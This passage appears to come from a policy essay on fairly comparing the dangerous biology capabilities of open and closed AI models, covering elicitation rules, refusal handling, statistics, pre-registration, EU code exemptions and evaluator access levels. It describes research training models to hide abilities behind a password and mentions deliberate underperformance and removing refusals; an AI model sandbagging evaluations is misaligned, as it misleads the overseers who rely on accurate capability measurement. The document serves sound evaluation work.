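An attacker-based standard still leaves two testers free to stop at different points. METR (2024) offers a more definite rule, which testers could apply to each model separately. They first split the tasks into a development set, for tuning, and a test set, for the reported score. They then sort the failures on the development set into three kinds:

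- Spurious failures have an easy fix and say little about ability. For example, the software may cut off the instructions.
- Real failures, such as faulty reasoning about a technical concept, have no obvious fix.
- Trade-offs have a fix that helps on some tasks and hurts on others. A model that checks every step may run out of tokens, but one that checks less may make more mistakes.

Testers can stop tuning once they have fixed all the spurious failures and dealt with the other major kinds, or once they have dealt with the five biggest causes of failure and new kinds keep appearing. On the test set, they repair spurious failures and generally leave the real ones alone. METR describes its recommendations as informed guesses and had not yet run a full evaluation this way.

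For comparing models, METR's rule has an advantage over equal hours of work. A downloaded model might need three days of repairs before it runs properly, while a closed model needs none, so with equal hours the repairs would use up the open model's tuning time. METR's rule should leave both models free of easily fixed faults, although the hours are harder to predict and testers have to judge which faults are easy to fix.

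Testers would need to apply the rule to each model from scratch. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes current methods as inconsistent and hard to transfer between models, so a prompt tuned on one model and reused on another will tend to favour the first. The institute asks its own researchers to set a baseline, run a pilot study and report the techniques that failed as well as those that worked. In a comparison, the failed techniques would show readers whether the testers tried equally hard with both models.

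METR also wants testers to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically, and ideally to have a second team try to improve it. In a comparison of open and closed models, the team that tuned each model could try to improve the other model's score.

Testers can measure how much their own procedure misses. *The Elicitation Game* describes training models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, and then trying to recover the ability without it. The score with the password is the full score, so the researchers knew how much there was to find. A tester could train an open model this way and run the usual elicitation on it. If the model scored 60 with the password and the procedure recovered 52 without it, the procedure would have missed eight points. That figure would be only a rough guide to the error on other models, because an ability that someone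 has deliberately hidden may be easier or harder to recover than one that a model fails to show for other reasons.

### Refusals and budgets

METR classes refusals as spurious failures. It lets testers fix the problem and rerun the task, patch it and continue, or count the run as a success. Counting refusals as successes is defensible in a safety assessment, where overestimating a model is usually a smaller mistake than underestimating it, but it can badly distort a comparison. If a closed model knows the answers to 70 of 100 questions but refuses 40 at random, it gets only 42 right. Counting its refusals as successes raises its score to 82, which is 12 points above what it knows, while the score of an open model that refuses nothing stays the same.

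The upper bound on the closed model's score is 82. Separating refusals by source makes the bounds more informative, because only the filter's refusals disappear when the developer switches it off. The EU's code requires developers to give evaluation teams the engineering support to find refusals and software faults that artificially lower scores.

Testers can estimate a model's score at every smaller budget from one run at the largest budget, if they record how many tokens it had used when it finished each task. The estimate fails if the model adjusts its behaviour to its budget. METR's list of failures includes models that give up with plenty of tokens left and models that choose a strategy too slow for the limit. Rerunning a sample of tasks with a small budget would show how much this affects the scores.

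METR advises testers who have several scaffolds to use the one that performs best. That is right for estimating what a model can do, but the result then depends on how good each scaffold is. A comparison should therefore include two scores per model, one from a scaffold that all the models share and one from the best scaffold the testers found for each.

### The same treatment for several open models

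Retraining every leading open model on OpenAI's scale would be expensive. A cheaper approach would be to remove refusals and add web browsing, the two changes that OpenAI credited with most of gpt-oss's improvement in biology. A well-equipped institute could probably do this for the three or four strongest open models. It would then have to guard or delete several capable models that refuse nothing.

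No single open model leads on every biology test, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that testing models one at a time can miss what people could do by combining models with different strengths. Testers can partly allow for this by reporting the best open score on each test.

However, the highest of many scores tends to be inflated by luck. If 13 equally able models each had a random error of two points, the top score would on average be about three points above their true level. Testers can avoid most of this inflation by using one set of runs to choose the best model and a fresh set to score it. The fresh runs won't help if a model does well only because the questions happen to suit it.

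### Tests that both models will answer

A harmless stand-in task requires the same kind of work as a dangerous one but uses a subject that few models refuse to discuss. Testers could follow the example of RefusalBench, which includes harmless and riskier versions of the same design work. Models can refuse the harmless versions too, so testers would still need to check how often they do.

The main worry about stand-ins is that they may not track hazardous skill. OpenAI roughly halved the biology in gpt-oss's original training data. If a developer filtered out mainly virology, its model could do well on ordinary cell biology and badly on pathogens. A stand-in based on cell biology would then make the gap in hazardous skill look smaller than it is. The opposite error would occur if a model had been trained more heavily on pathogens than on the rest of biology.

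Developers could check whether harmless stand-in tasks are good enough for comparing models by running a helpful-only variant on both the harmless and the hazardous versions of the same tasks. Outside testers could do the same with open models whose refusals have been removed. If the gap between two models is about the same on both versions, the stand-in is probably good enough for comparing that pair. If not, the testers should report how much the gap differs. Because this check requires hazardous tasks, stand-ins reduce the need for hazardous testing but don't eliminate it.

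All the models should answer the same questions, and testers should record which ones each model got right. This costs nothing and makes the gap more precise. Suppose two models each score about 50% on a test with *n* questions. If a tester treats the two scores as unrelated, the standard error of the gap is about √(0.5/*n*). If the tester compares the models question by question, it is about √(*d*/*n*), where *d* is the share of questions that exactly one of them got right. With *d* at 20%, the 95% margins are:

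| Test | Questions | Scores treated as unrelated | Compared question by question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 322 | ±8 points | ±5 points |
| World Class Bio | 96 | ±14 points | ±9 points |

A six-point lead on the virology test could therefore be convincing in one analysis and inconclusive in the other, while the same lead on World Class Bio would be inconclusive in both.

Testers should choose the tests before they see any results, as CAISI did. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) proposes a general protocol for pre-registering AI evaluations, which means publishing the plan first, and for reporting them. The plan should include a rule for dropping tests, such as "we exclude any test on which a model scores above 90%". Otherwise, testers could drop an easy test after seeing which side it helps. Publishing the plan doesn't show whether a model was trained on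 the test questions, so at least some tests should be private.

### Does the guidance cover open against closed?

Developers who sign the EU's code must protect their models against theft, but a model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. The commitment doesn't explain how to determine which model is less capable. The code's glossary defines "model" in this comparison as a single version, so the choice of version could decide the result.

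Suppose the best open model scores 50, and a closed model scores 42 as sold, with refusals marked wrong, but would score 70 if it didn't refuse. Judged on the version on sale, the closed model is weaker than the open one, so its developer wouldn't have to protect it under this commitment. But a thief could retrain the stolen model to stop refusing, and it would then score 20 points higher than the best open model. The exemption makes sense only if the developer compares both models without refusals and after equally thorough elicitation.

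The same code has a better procedure elsewhere, which lets a developer skip outside evaluation if it shows that its model is as safe as an approved reference model. The developer has to run benchmarks of general and risk-specific ability under the code's rules on model evaluation. The new model must score no higher than the reference model, apart from negligible differences, and the developer must allow a safety margin for measurement error. Applying similar rules to the theft exemption would solve much of the problem.

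The Frontier Model Forum gives advice on comparing a new model with an earlier one that developers already consider safe. It recommends prompting both models in the same way, comparing them at similar stages of development, and checking whether a low score comes from refusals or deliberate underperformance. This advice also applies to comparing open and closed models, but it doesn't account for users being able to modify only the open ones. METR mentions open release only as a reason to elicit a model's capabilities thoroughly, and the AI Security Institute's account of its protocol doesn't discuss open models.

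Developers of open models have also published less about their testing. The Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) found published elicitation methods for Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but none for five other models, including the open models Llama 4, DeepSeek R1 and GLM-4.6. According to a companion table, Meta mentioned expert-designed tests for Llama 4 without describing the methods. Meta's later report on Code World Model and Reflection AI's report on Beam gave far more detail, so disclosure is improving.

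Reports on closed models also have gaps. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) examined reports on Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and none gave full details of elicitation. All three included the Virology Capabilities Test, but only Google gave confidence intervals, and only Anthropic and OpenAI gave a human baseline.

### Who should get the versions with safeguards off?

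Without outside access, only the developer can test a closed model with its safeguards off, usually in its own test software. An outside institute given access to that version could test it and the best open models in the same setup. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that outside evaluators also find blind spots and make it harder for developers to publish only their best runs. A forum essay, *model evals for dangerous capabilities*, recommends that developers give evaluators at least a helpful-only version with the filters off.

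Charnock and colleagues also describe the risks. A malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model for a cyberattack. Evaluators could leak ways around the safeguards, or carry know-how from one company to another. Developers would also need staff to manage the access.

The risk depends heavily on what the evaluator can do with the model. Charnock and colleagues sort access into three levels:

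| Level | What the evaluator can do |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Send questions and read the answers, including from a helpful-only version with the filters off |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal data, such as word probabilities, and train the model on their own data |
| White-box | See and change the model's internal workings, and control how further training works |

Most of the seven steps need only black-box access, which reveals little about how the developer built the model. Grey-box access would let outsiders give a closed model the same biology training as an open one, but evaluators might use it to work out trade secrets such as the model's size. Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage this risk by keeping the model on their own servers and using temporary accounts, audit logs and confidentiality agreements.

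Those logs are in some tension with the EU's code, under which developers may not store or analyse an outside evaluator's test runs without the evaluator's express permission. The rule stops a developer from learning the test questions, but it also makes it harder to catch an evaluator who misuses the model, unless the two sides agree on monitoring in advance or a third party keeps the logs.

The danger from black-box access also depends on how much more capable the closed model is in biology than the best open model with its refusals removed, because a rogue evaluator would gain only that extra capability. If the gap is small, sharing the closed model adds little risk. A large gap makes sharing more dangerous but also gives governments more reason to want an accurate measurement. This favours giving a few vetted institutes access to these versions over keeping them entirely in-house or sharing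 them widely.

Current access falls short of that, because developers mostly keep helpful-only variants in-house and give outsiders little time. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. SecureBio also had one week with GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The EU's code suggests at least 20 business days, or four weeks, for most evaluations.

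Short access probably makes the gap look too small, because outside testers can keep improving an open model's results for months after release but have only days with the closed model. With longer access, though, the developer may change the model during testing and release a different version from the one evaluators tested. Vetted-customer programmes, such as Anthropic's for life-science organisations, could let approved laboratories run harmless biology tests for longer, although the models they provide keep some safeguards.

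### A checklist for reading a published comparison

- Which version of the closed model did the testers use, and who can get it?
- Did they mark refusals wrong, leave them out, or let another model answer?
- Did either model refuse a larger share of the questions than the size of the gap? If so, the order of the two models may be uncertain.
- Was the open model the strongest available on this kind of test at the time?
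- Did either model get training, tools or a budget that the other didn't?
- Did the same team run both models on the same questions with the same software?
- Is the gap larger than its margin of error, and are both scores well below the maximum?
- When did the testers run each model, and has the developer changed the model or its filters since?
- Does the conclusion concern the same kind of user as the test?
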